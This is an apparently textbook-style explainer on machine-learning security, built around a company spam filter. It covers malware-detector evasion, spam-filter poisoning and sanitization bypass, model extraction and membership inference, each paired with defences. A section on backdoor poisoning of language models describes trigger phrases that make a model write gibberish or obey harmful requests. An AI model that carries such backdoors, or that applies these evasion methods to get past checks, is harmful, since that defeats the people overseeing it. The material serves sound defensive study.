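Outsiders can't measure how the parts of Gmail's system affect one another, since Google keeps most of them secret. To study such interactions, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built their own malware detector, OBELISK, which they describe in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*. Its design follows what antivirus companies have disclosed about their products. OBELISK is a cascade in which each stage either gives a verdict or passes the file to a slower stage.

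| Stage | How it judges a program | Time per file |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Compares it with 236 patterns from malware and a list of known harmless files | Hundredths of a second |
| Tree ensemble | Scores features of the file without running it | About 0.3 seconds |
| Emulation | Runs it in a simulated copy of Windows and classifies its behaviour with a neural network | About 8 seconds |

In the standard version, every file that the first two stages don't recognise as malware or as a known harmless program goes to the emulator. Malware usually stops early, but most harmless programs go all the way through, so the average file takes at least four seconds.

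Ponte and colleagues saved time by giving the tree ensemble two thresholds. Let p be its estimate of the probability that a file is malicious. The system accepts the file if p ≤ δ, blocks it if p ≥ 1 − δ, and runs the emulator only if p lies between these thresholds. They tried 12 values of δ from 0.0001 to 0.037, in three variants that differ in how much data the later stages learn from. Most of these versions were about ten times as fast as the standard one.

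On unaltered files, the savings reduced performance only slightly. The version with the widest δ and the least training data detected about 96% of malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%. Its neural network learned from 3,373 emulation reports, compared with 67,611 for the standard version. Versions that used all the reports took more than 100 hours to train, most of it spent running programs in the emulator.

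To test robustness, the researchers added harmless content to 700 malicious programs and counted an attack as successful if any of several altered versions of a program got through. The standard system was the most robust in almost every test, and the variant with the least training data was the least robust. With a wide δ, an attacker who misleads the tree ensemble gets past the whole system. Training the last stage on few examples removes the remaining protection, because that stage then catches almost none of the altered programs that reach it.

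The mail filter shows why the width matters. Suppose the company has a slow check that compares account numbers with earlier invoices, and runs it only on messages that score between a lower threshold and 3. The padded invoice scores 2.7, so it gets the check. If the fraudster also disguises "urgent", the score falls to 1.5. The check still catches him if the lower threshold is 1, but if the company raises it to 2 to save time, the message goes straight to the inbox. A test on ordinary mail might show no difference between the two settings.

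### Signatures and failed analyses

The signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks on the standard system when the attacker didn't know them, and about 25% when the attacker did. On unaltered files, the signatures and the list of harmless programs together correctly settled only 13% of cases, so the signatures must have stopped most of the attacks they caught by detecting something the attacks added.

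An earlier study of a similar cascade, *SLIFER* (2024), explains how this happens. Some of the harmless content that the attack inserted contained patterns found in malware signatures, so a few altered programs triggered signatures that the originals had not. The table gives the share of malware programs that SLIFER still detected after they were altered by attacks built against its tree ensemble. It had detected all of them before the changes.

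| Version of SLIFER | Harmless sections inserted | Harmless bytes appended |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86% | 87% |
| Without emulation | 76% | 80% |
| Without signatures | 71% | 77% |

Removing the signatures did more harm than removing the emulator, even though signatures are the oldest and simplest part of the system. But an attacker who knows the signatures can choose content that doesn't match them, as the later study confirmed. Antivirus products often store signatures on customers' machines, where attackers can extract them, so a company should assume attackers know them when it measures its detection rate.

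The other weakness is how the system handles a failed analysis. SLIFER treated a file as harmless if the emulator crashed, which accounted for about half of the altered programs it missed in the test with inserted sections. Treating such files as malicious would have caught these programs, but it would have raised the false-positive rate on one of the two data sets from 6% to 26%. A company could hold the files for a person to examine, if there are few enough of them. Ponte and colleagues excluded files that crashed the analysis from their evaluation, so their figures don't cover evasion by this route.

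Their attackers also targeted only the first two stages. Someone who designed an attack against the entire cascade would do at least as well, so the true robustness is probably lower than the researchers measured. The signatures also had an advantage, because the researchers collected them in April 2025 and tested them on malware from 2022. The signatures would probably detect less of the malware in a new campaign.

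An attack can slow the system down for everyone even if the last stage stops it, because altered files are larger and more of them reach the emulator. Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether an attacker could deliberately overload the system.

They recommend the standard version when detection matters most and a delay of several seconds is acceptable. When files must pass quickly but training can take a long time, they prefer a version with a moderate δ of about 0.003 that learns from all the data. The mail company's choice depends on how many attachments it handles. At four seconds each, one machine can process about 21,600 files a day. That may be enough for a small firm, but a service that handles hundreds of billions of files a week has to filter them first.

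## Training data: poisoning and the defences against it

Adding stages to a filter doesn't protect the data it learns from, which the fraudster can still poison.

### Routes in and aims

Outsiders can reach training data by four main routes:

| Route | In the mail filter | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| User feedback | Reports, and mail that users leave in the inbox | A contractor with a mailbox; any spammer |
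| Scraped data | A public spam collection that the company downloads | Anyone who can change one of its sources |
| Bought labels | Outside workers paid to sort messages | A dishonest worker |
| Pretrained parts | A text encoder that another organisation trained | Anyone who poisoned the encoder's training data |

Other security products also risk learning from data that attackers supply. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) points out that companies update threat detectors with data from platforms such as VirusTotal, where attackers can also submit entries. Samples altered to evade a classifier can also poison it if it is retrained on them, as when altered apps entered monthly retraining in the 2026 Android benchmark.

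A poisoner may want the filter to fail generally, to make one chosen error (such as blocking a rival's offer), or to respond to a hidden trigger like the invented reference code. Any test on ordinary mail reveals general failure. A filter with one chosen error handles all other mail normally, and a filter with a hidden trigger seems fine until the attacker uses the trigger.

### The attack on SpamBayes

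In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. Their attacker could write any text but not choose the headers, and the filter was always trained on his messages as spam. He needed no mailbox and no false reports, because his messages really were spam and honest users would label them correctly.

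In the dictionary attack, each message contains tens of thousands of ordinary words. SpamBayes gives each word w a spam value,

P(w) = H · S(w) / (H · S(w) + S · H(w)),

where S and H are the numbers of spam and legitimate training messages, and S(w) and H(w) are the numbers of each that contain w. Suppose there are 5,000 of each kind, and "agenda" occurs in 50 legitimate messages and no spam. Its value is 0. After 101 dictionary messages it is 0.66, so "agenda" now counts as evidence of spam. A word that occurs in 2,000 legitimate messages rises only from 0 to 0.05, so the attack works mainly through less common words.

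Nelson and colleagues trained the spam filter SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. When they added 101 attack messages, about 1% of the total, containing the 90,000 most common words from online discussions, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. When attack messages made up 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other messages combined. A limit on message length would stop this version of the attack, but the researchers expect that attackers could adapt to such checks.

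Nelson and colleagues also tested a focused attack, designed to block one future message. For example, a contractor who wants to block a competitor's bid might send spam containing the competitor's name, products and employees. In a test with 20 target messages, the attacker guessed 30% of each target's words and sent 300 attack messages, and the filter changed its verdict on 60% of the targets. The proportion of poisoned mail is uncertain, because they describe the 300 messages as 16% of the training mail but give the inbox size as 5,000, which would make them 6%.

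### Rejecting messages that do harm

Their main defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each message before the filter learns from it:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the available mail.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Compare the two filters' errors on the 50 test messages.
4. Repeat with new draws, five times in all, and reject the candidate if the average harm is too large.

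Adding a dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average. Ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. In what Nelson and colleagues call a small initial experiment, a cut-off between these values caught every dictionary message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary ones. RONI failed against the focused attack because the message that attack targets has not arrived yet, so it can't be among the test messages.

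In the company's filter, RONI would catch a dictionary message because learning it as spam would raise the weights of "agenda", "minutes" and thousands of other words at once. But the fraudster could send 300 harmless messages containing "urgent" and "invoice", which would make up only 0.6% of a training set of 50,000. If nobody reports them and each one lowers each word's weight by 0.002, a single message moves the score of his fake invoice from 4.0 to 3.996, too little to change any verdict. All 300 together lower it to 2.8, and the invoice reaches the inbox.

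A single message has more influence in RONI's small training samples, but rarely enough for RONI to reject it. With a cut-off above 4.4 errors, RONI would reject one of these messages only if it caused about five errors among 50 test messages, and few random samples of 50 contain five fake invoices. Jagielski and colleagues found the same weakness on other data. They poisoned a house-price model with many records that each had a small effect, and RONI left the model with an error 18% higher than it had with no defence.

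Nelson and colleagues also tried recalculating SpamBayes's thresholds after each training run, since a dictionary attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail alike. The filter then stopped classifying legitimate mail as spam. But even with 1% attack mail, it put almost all spam in its "unsure" category, which users would have to sort themselves.

### Trimmed training

TRIM, the defence that Jagielski and colleagues propose, selects a whole set of records that fit together. They designed it for regression, in which a model predicts a number, such as a loan's interest rate. The defender has N records and assumes that p of them are poisoned:

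1. Fit the model to N − p records chosen at random.
2. Measure the model's error on all N records.
3. Keep the N − p records with the smallest errors, and fit the model again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total error on the kept records stops changing.

A simple example is a model that predicts the average for everyone, trained on six records with the values 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 60. The defender assumes one record is bad. If TRIM's first random choice leaves out 14, the average is 21.2. The record furthest from that is 60, so TRIM drops it and restores 14. The new average is 12, the next round keeps the same five records, and the process stops.

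The researchers tested TRIM on data about house prices, loans and doses of the blood thinner warfarin, with poison making up 4% to 20% of the training set. Without a defence, 20% poison changed the predicted warfarin dose by about 139% or more for half the patients. With TRIM, the mean squared error stayed within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data, and training on the house data took 0.02 seconds. Older statistical methods for ignoring outliers did far worse, because the poisoned records resembled normal ones.

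Jagielski and colleagues also prove a bound. Let α be the number of poisoned records divided by the number of clean ones. If TRIM finds the best possible selection, its mean squared error on at least a share 1 − α of the clean records is at most

1 / (1 − α)

times the training loss of a model fitted only to clean data. For α = 0.2 the factor is 1.25. The bound holds for any attack, but TRIM may settle on a worse selection. The 1% result is weaker evidence than it looks, since the attacks in the test were optimised against models without TRIM.

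TRIM also requires p as an input, and in these experiments it received the true number. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) reports that the error increases if the defender guesses p too low or too high. A low guess leaves some poison in the data, while a high one makes TRIM discard clean records that the model needs.

The company could apply the same idea to its filter by dropping the messages that fit worst. That would remove some crude false reports, along with honest examples of unusual mail. It would probably not remove the fraudster's 300 harmless messages. If they come from a domain more than a week old, each scores 2.0, below the threshold of 3, so the filter already classifies them as legitimate.

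### Attacks designed to pass the checks

Many defences remove unusual records before training. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to get past five such defences, each removing the most unusual 5% of each class. Two of them measured a record's distance from its class average, one only along the line joining the two class averages. The other three measured, respectively, a record's error under a model trained on all the data, how poorly it matched the data's main patterns, and its distance to the fifth-nearest record.

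The attacker could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data, or about 124 messages for the Enron emails. The classifier was a linear support vector machine.

| Data | Training examples | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, spam or legitimate | 4,137 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | 25,000 | 12% | 29% |

The checks failed even though they removed more records than the attacker had added, partly because he placed his records close together. Suppose each record is a single number, and the clean ones are the whole numbers from 0 to 50. A lone poisoned record at 100 is 54 away from its fifth-nearest neighbour, so it stands out. But six poisoned records spaced 0.1 apart, from 100 to 100.5, each have five neighbours within 0.5. Most clean records are 3 away from their fifth-nearest neighbour, so the poisoned records look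 more normal than the clean ones.

Clustering also defeats two of the other checks. A model trained on all the data reduces its total loss more by fitting a whole cluster than by fitting one stray record, so its errors on the cluster become small. A large enough cluster becomes one of the data's main patterns. The two checks based on class averages are harder to evade, because 3% of the data can't move an average far. To evade them, Koh and colleagues calculated which records would do the most harm while staying within the permitted distance.

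An attacker can cluster poisoned records with almost no loss of effect. For support vector machines and logistic regression, another common linear method, copies of two distinct records, one in each class, can provably have the same effect as any larger variety of poisoned records. The proof assumes that the region of permitted records is fixed and has no gaps or dents. Deleting duplicates helps the defender little, because the attacker can add small random differences to each copy.

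A stronger penalty on large weights can increase a poisoned model's error. The penalty limits the effect of each poisoned record, but it also makes it harder for the model to fit both the clean and the poisoned records. In the Enron test, a stronger penalty generally increased the error when the defence checked each record's distance from the class average.

These attackers had advantages that a spammer would lack. They knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method, and their word counts did not have to form readable messages. The checks also work better on some data than on others. Koh and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, on two image datasets, no attack of this size can greatly increase the error if the defender combines both checks based on class averages, but a company can't assume that its mail resembles those images.

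### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, don't try to identify bad records. They limit how many models each record can affect:

1. Apply a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each record into a number, and use that number to assign the record to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Run every model on a new object and return the most common answer.

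The hash must depend only on the record itself. Adding a record then changes only one part, so it can change only one model's vote. Training must also be repeatable, with fixed random seeds, so that unchanged data always produce the same model.

Suppose 51 filters vote 40 to 11 that a message is spam. Each inserted or removed training record can move at most one vote from "spam" to "legitimate", which reduces the lead of 29 by two. After 14 changes the vote is at worst 26 to 25, and the answer is still "spam". A fifteenth could reverse it. Ignoring ties, the number of changes that a verdict is certain to survive is

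(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down.

Altering an existing record counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, so this verdict is safe against seven altered records. A verdict decided by 26 votes to 25 has no protection.

The defence lowers accuracy because each model learns from only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi report these results for images. The last column gives the number of training images an attacker can insert or remove with at least half of the test images still classified correctly.

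| Data | Training images | Models | Clean accuracy | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Road signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Road signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

Using more models raises the highest possible guarantee, which is about k/2 for k models, but the actual guarantee approaches that limit only if the models are good enough to agree. On photographs and road signs, the larger number of models gave lower accuracy and a weaker guarantee.

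If the company split 50,000 messages among 51 filters, each would learn from about 980. The guarantee of 14 changes would cover 0.03% of the training set. To withstand 500 poisoned messages, or 1% of the set, the company would need at least 1,000 filters that all agreed. Each would train on about 50 messages, which is too few to produce a useful filter in most cases.

The method would protect the company better if it assigned each example to a part by hashing the address of the mailbox that supplied it. All of one mailbox's examples would then go to the same part, so 14 dishonest mailboxes could not reverse a vote of 40 to 11, however many false reports they sent. This would be effective against the contractor, but an outside spammer could still reach every part, because he can write to every mailbox in the company.

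Levine and Feizi also have a version of their defence for attackers who can change labels but not records. Each model learns general patterns from all the records without their labels, and uses the labels from only its own part of the data. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 such models reached 89.0% accuracy, and the predictions for half of the test images withstood 392 changed labels. In spam filtering, this guarantee would cover dishonest reports about genuine mail but not mail sent to poison the filter, because spammers write the text of their own messages.

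*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) somewhat strengthens the original method's guarantees by splitting the training data into smaller parts and using each to train several models. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, there may not be much more to gain, because splitting and voting with the most data-efficient learning method is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also protects against hidden triggers, provided that the trigger would not fool a classifier trained on clean data.

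### Data from the web

A company that downloads training data also depends on people it has never dealt with. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes two attacks that guarantee malicious examples will appear in large public datasets, and examines how feasible the attacks are on ten popular ones.

Some datasets contain web addresses instead of the content itself, often for legal or cost reasons. An attacker can exploit this by changing a page after the dataset's maintainers have looked at it and before somebody downloads it. To prevent this, the maintainers can publish a cryptographic hash of each item, a short value that changes if the item does, and the downloader can discard anything that doesn't match. This also discards pages that changed for innocent reasons. Researchers supplied the code for such checks to the most popular download tool.

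The other attack targets sites that the public can edit and that archivists copy on a predictable schedule. The attacker makes an edit just before the copy, so it is archived before moderators remove it. To prevent this, archivists can take copies in a random order, or wait for the moderators' corrections and apply them.

In 2023 the researchers knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size. But both attacks let an attacker choose exactly which examples to insert, so a defender can't assume the poison is a random or typical sample of the web. Even a small percentage of a web-scale dataset is a very large number of examples, and an attacker may need far fewer.

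### When the number matters more than the share

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested how many poisoned documents are enough to compromise a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

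The attack worked on every size of model with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model on harmful requests, some of which contained a trigger and were paired with an obedient answer. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

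SpamBayes's arithmetic suggests one way this can happen. The filter adjusts each word's value according to how often it has seen the word:

f(w) = (s · x + N(w) · P(w)) / (s + N(w)).

Here x is a neutral starting value, s sets how strongly the filter holds to it, and N(w) is the number of training messages that contain w. Take x = 0.5 and s = 1, and suppose an invented reference code occurs only in the fraudster's harmless messages. P(w) is then 0, and after nine messages the code's value is 0.05, whether the filter trains on 5,000 messages or five million, because no clean message contains the code. Genuine spam keeps up the value of a common word such as "invoice", so more clean data weakens the attack. Souly and colleagues suggest another reason for their own result, which is that larger language models learn from fewer examples.

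Their result covers only language models, not linear filters or tree ensembles, so 250 documents can't be treated as a threshold for a mail filter. The main experiments tested a simple, conspicuous behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would lose some to data cleaning. Further training on clean data also slowly weakened a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in.

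The finding undermines defences that rely on an estimate of the percentage of poisoned data. A defender who sets TRIM to assume that 1% of a very large dataset is bad would discard a great deal of clean data, and might still keep the poisoned records if the model fits them well. The checks that Koh and colleagues defeated have the same problem. RONI would miss a hidden trigger because it measures harm only on ordinary messages, which the trigger doesn't affect.

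Splitting and voting has the advantage that its guarantee is stated as a number of records rather than a share of the data. To withstand 250 insertions, the company would need at least 500 filters. Each filter would learn from about 100 messages if the company had 50,000, and from about 10,000 if it had five million. More clean data therefore helps this defence even when it doesn't dilute the poison's effect. Training hundreds of large language models on separate parts of the data would take far too much compute, but training hundreds of linear filters is practical.

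### Controls on where the data come from

Several useful controls don't require changing the learning method. The company can start by recording the provenance of every training example: who sent the message, when it arrived, which mailbox supplied the label, and whether a person chose that label or the system assumed it. Without this record, the company can't find the fraudster's other 299 messages after discovering one.

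The company can also save a snapshot of the training data every night and sign its cryptographic hash. If somebody later changes an old example, the signature no longer matches. The snapshot must include the labels, which the signatures in the solar-power example left unprotected. Signing the snapshot doesn't detect reports that were already false when they came in.

Limiting each reporter's influence makes large attacks harder. If the training set accepts at most five examples from any one mailbox, an insider needs 100 mailboxes to supply 500. Outside senders need a separate cap, for instance on messages from each domain, because one spammer can reach many mailboxes. The spammer can register more domains, but each costs money and leaves another trace. Differential privacy, a training method covered in the next section, also limits how much a single record can change the model.

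Before each new version of the filter goes live, the company can run it on a test set that administrators have checked by hand and user reports can't change. A dictionary attack that blocks a third of legitimate mail would fail this test. To catch errors the attacker has chosen, the set should include known fake invoices and offers from important suppliers. It can't include a trigger that only the attacker knows. The company should compare each new version with a fixed older version as well as the previous night's. If it used only the previous night's and accepted a loss of 0.2 percentage points each time, an attacker could lower the detection rate by six points in a month.

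If a version fails, the company can go back to the last good one, provided it has kept the weights. It must also remove the bad examples, or the next nightly job will train on them again. Rolling back works less well after a slow attack. If the fraudster sent his 300 messages over two months, the last clean version was not trained on any spam from that period. The company would do better to take the current data, delete everything sent from his domains and retrain, which it can do only if it recorded where each message came from.

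## Model outputs: what the answers give away

Even if the company keeps its training data clean, outsiders can use the filter's answers to copy the model, search for a message that gets through, or find out whether a particular record was in the training data.

### Outputs besides the verdict

The verdict is the obvious output, but others can tell an outsider more:

| Output | In the mail filter | What an outsider can learn |
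|---|---|---|
| Score | A number in a message header | How much each word counts |
| Error message | A bounce for an address that doesn't exist | Anything the filter wrote into the returned copy |
| Explanation | A note that "urgent" sent a message to junk | Which word to change |
| Visible action | A tracking image that loads when someone opens the message | That the message probably reached an inbox |
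| Response time | A longer delay when a slow extra check runs | That the fast check was uncertain |

Researchers imitated Proofpoint's mail filter, and then got past it, using scores that the product wrote into message headers. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that when a message was sent to an invalid address, the customer's mail server could return it with the header still in it. An outsider could therefore collect scores without having a mailbox on that server.

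Proofpoint rated the problem low-severity. It argued that the copied score was an intermediate value, that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also ran a second engine that scores mail differently for each recipient. It gave no success rate for the attack. Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail for invalid addresses before it reached the server that sends the bounces. Customers could also remove the header without weakening the filtering, though some used it to see the scores in other systems.

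### Copying a model from its scores

A logistic model is a linear model that turns its score into a probability, or confidence. With two features, the confidence is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))).

An attacker who sees p can reverse this step, because ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. That leaves three unknowns, so he needs three answers:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Confidence | ln(p / (1 − p)) | What he learns |
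|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.27 | −0.99 | b is about −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.99 | w₁ is about 0.99 + 0.99, or 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.62 | 0.49 | w₂ is about 0.49 + 0.99, or 1.5 |

Copying a two-class logistic model with d features takes d + 1 queries, however much data its owner trained it on. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied such models with 41 queries on average, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested.

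At the time, the prediction services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned precise confidence scores. Tramèr and colleagues used 650 queries to copy a handwritten-digit recognition model on Amazon's service, which took 70 seconds and cost seven cents. They attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts. They used 11,125 queries to copy a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters, and the copy matched the original on 99.96% of test inputs.

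Decision trees have no such equation, but each leaf of a tree often has its own confidence value. The attacker changes one feature at a time, and a new value shows that the input has reached a different leaf. BigML also answered queries with some features left blank, which let the attacker explore the tree from the top down. For a tree with 318 leaves, this cut the queries needed from 101,057 to 29,609. *TrEEStealer* (2026) points out that a service can easily prevent the faster version by refusing incomplete queries. The slower version would still work. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that forests of many trees would be harder to copy closely, but did not test this.

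These results describe the services of 2016. Later researchers copied larger models, usually less exactly. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes how one group stole language classifiers in 2020 by querying them with random or unrelated text, and how another recovered part of the weights of commercial language models in 2024. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), attacks that recover weights relied on services that returned the logarithms of word probabilities or let users adjust them. Providers then restricted both features. The same review describes a tool that identifies which of 42 language-model versions an application uses, with over 95% accuracy after eight interactions. If the model is public, the attacker can download it instead of copying it.

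### Copying a model from verdicts or explanations

Without confidences, the attacker can look for the boundary between the two verdicts. In the two-feature model, (0, 0) gets one verdict and (1, 0) the other, so the boundary crosses the line between them. He tests the midpoint, keeps the half in which the verdict changes, and repeats. Ten tests locate the crossing at x₁ = 0.5 to within 0.001. Ten more find that the boundary crosses the other axis at x₂ = 0.67. Both crossings fit

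2x₁ + 1.5x₂ = 1,

which is the model's boundary. The attacker still doesn't know the confidences, but he can predict every verdict.

This search doesn't work on the mail filter's yes-or-no features, because a message either contains the word "agenda" or doesn't. The attacker can instead train a rough copy, query the real model on the inputs the copy is least certain about, and retrain the copy on the answers. With this method, Tramèr and colleagues needed 827 queries on average to match a linear model on more than 99% of inputs, about 20 times as many as when the model returned confidences. The method worked about equally well when they could send only raw records and the service computed the features, as a mail filter does.

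Explanations can reveal more than scores do. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would reverse a decision, such as the extra income an applicant would need to get a loan. For an object at (0, 0), the nearest point on the boundary above is (0.32, 0.24). The shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the ratio of the two changes, 0.32 to 0.24, equals the ratio of the weights, 2 to 1.5. One explanation therefore reveals the whole boundary if the features can take any value and the service measures changes by straight-line distance.

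*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes recent calculations of how many counterfactual queries are enough to copy a linear classifier. If the service returns robust counterfactuals, which are meant to hold even if the model changes slightly, the attacker must also query it for ordinary predictions.

### Searching without a copy

A fraudster who wants only one invoice to get through doesn't need to copy the classifier. If he sees scores, he can try one change at a time and keep those that lower the score. If he sees only verdicts, he can start from a message that already gets through and gradually change it into the one he wants to send, undoing any change that sends it to junk. Verdicts alone can be enough, as they were for Boucher and colleagues' disguised text.

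Tramèr and colleagues note that both theory and experiments suggest copying a model is harder than evading it. They also cite a parallel study in which substitutes that agreed with the real model about 80% of the time were good enough for transfer attacks, so even an imperfect copy can be useful for evasion. A defence that makes perfect copying impractical may therefore do little to stop evasion.

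### Finding out what was in the training data

Membership inference works because models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on. Shokri and colleagues introduced the attack for machine-learning models in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) and tested it on Google's and Amazon's services. The harm depends on the data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals that person's diagnosis.

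Shokri and colleagues' attack has three steps:

1. Train several "shadow models" that imitate the target, on data the attacker controls.
2. Record their answers on records they learned from and on records they didn't.
3. Train another classifier to tell the two sets of answers apart, and use it on the target's answers.

*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that a simpler rule does nearly as well: guess that a record was in the training data if the target's confidence exceeds a threshold. But a single threshold treats all records alike, and a model will be confident about an ordinary newsletter whether or not it was trained on that copy.

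In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues compare the target model's answer with what they would expect for that particular record. They train one group of shadow models with the record and another without it. They convert each model's confidence p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which roughly follows a normal distribution, and fit a normal distribution to each group's values. They then calculate how much more likely the target's answer is under the first distribution than the second.

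Suppose a competitor wants to know whether a company's filter learned from a confidential offer. The converted confidences average 4 for shadow models that learned from the offer and 2 for those that didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. The company's filter gives a confidence of 0.98, which converts to 3.9 and is about 1,250 times as likely if the filter learned from the offer. If the averages for a newsletter were 4 and 3.8, the same confidence would be about equally likely either way, so the competitor couldn't tell whether the filter had learned from the newsletter.

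### Why average accuracy misleads

Researchers used to judge membership inference attacks by how often they guessed correctly on an equal mix of records from inside and outside the training data. Carlini and colleagues show the problem with this measure by comparing two imaginary attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Only the first seriously harms anyone, although both have the same average accuracy.

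The simple threshold attack has an average accuracy of about 60% on a CIFAR-10 image classifier. Yet among the 1% of images that it scores as most likely to be in the training data, it is right only 48% of the time. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate (the share of training records that the attack identifies) at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. At that rate, their attack identified 8.4% of the training images and Shokri and colleagues' attack identified 0.3%, although the average accuracies were much closer, at 63.8% and 59.6%.

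A low false-positive rate matters even more when few of the candidates were in the training data. Suppose the competitor tests 10,000 documents, 100 of which were in the filter's training data. An attack with the rates above correctly identifies about eight of the 100 and wrongly flags about ten others. An attack that is right 60% of the time on both groups identifies 60 but wrongly flags 3,960, so its answers are almost useless.

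Membership-inference attacks are still improving. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) claims to raise the true-positive rate by over 25% at low false-positive rates.

### Rounding or hiding the scores

Rounding takes the least effort. If the two-feature model reports 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, the attacker calculates a bias of about −0.85 and weights of about 1.7 and 1.25. All three are around 15% too small, but because they shrink together, the boundary hardly moves:

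2x₁ + 1.48x₂ = 1.

Rounding errors don't always cancel out, but an attacker can reduce their effect with more queries. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding confidences to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attack on logistic models with several classes. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than an attack using only the predicted labels. Rounding protected decision trees better, because it gives different leaves the same confidence. For most classification trees they tested, rounding to three or four places severely weakened the attack.

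Returning only the verdict gives more protection, since extracting a linear model then took about 20 times as many queries. The company loses little, because the mail server needs only a verdict and the help desk can read scores in the internal log. Other users lose more, since a fraud team uses scores to decide which cases to examine first, and a doctor should treat a 51% result differently from a 99% one. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes this trade-off between usefulness and security as critical.

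Deciding who needs each output makes more sense than using one rule for everyone. The fraud team can have exact scores if the scores stay on its own screens. A service that sells predictions can't separate users from attackers so easily, because any customer could be copying the model. Someone refused a loan has a much better claim to an explanation than someone whose mail went to junk. The bank could name the main reasons without giving the exact change that would reverse the decision, although the applicant would then know less about what to do.

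### Limiting queries and checking identities

If the company lets each mailbox receive ten messages an hour from unknown senders, or 240 a day, 827 queries take three and a half days. But the models in that test had only about 40 unknowns. If a filter with 10,000 words also took 20 queries per unknown, copying it through one mailbox would take more than two years, while the company retrained it every night.

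Finding an evasion takes much less time than copying the whole model. Lowd and Meek's quicker search for good words needed 4,262 test messages on the maximum-entropy filter, which would take about 18 days through one mailbox, and a lucky fraudster might find enough padding in an afternoon. Query limits are therefore better at preventing a full copy than a single evasion.

An attacker with 20 mailboxes could finish the 18-day search in less than a day. The company can make this difficult by giving mailboxes only to people whose identity it has checked and closing them when contracts end. A public service with free registration would find it harder to restrict mailboxes this way. Limits can also block legitimate mail, for example when a sales department receives dozens of enquiries after a trade fair. The company might therefore start by alerting an administrator instead of holding messages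 back.

### Detecting runs of similar queries

An attacker searching for an evasion usually submits many slightly different versions of one object. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed a detector that stores past queries and raises an alarm when a new one is too similar to several of them. The detector doesn't change the classifier, so a company could add it alongside an existing one. The three researchers also devised attacks on the detector, called query blinding, that disguise the similarity between queries.

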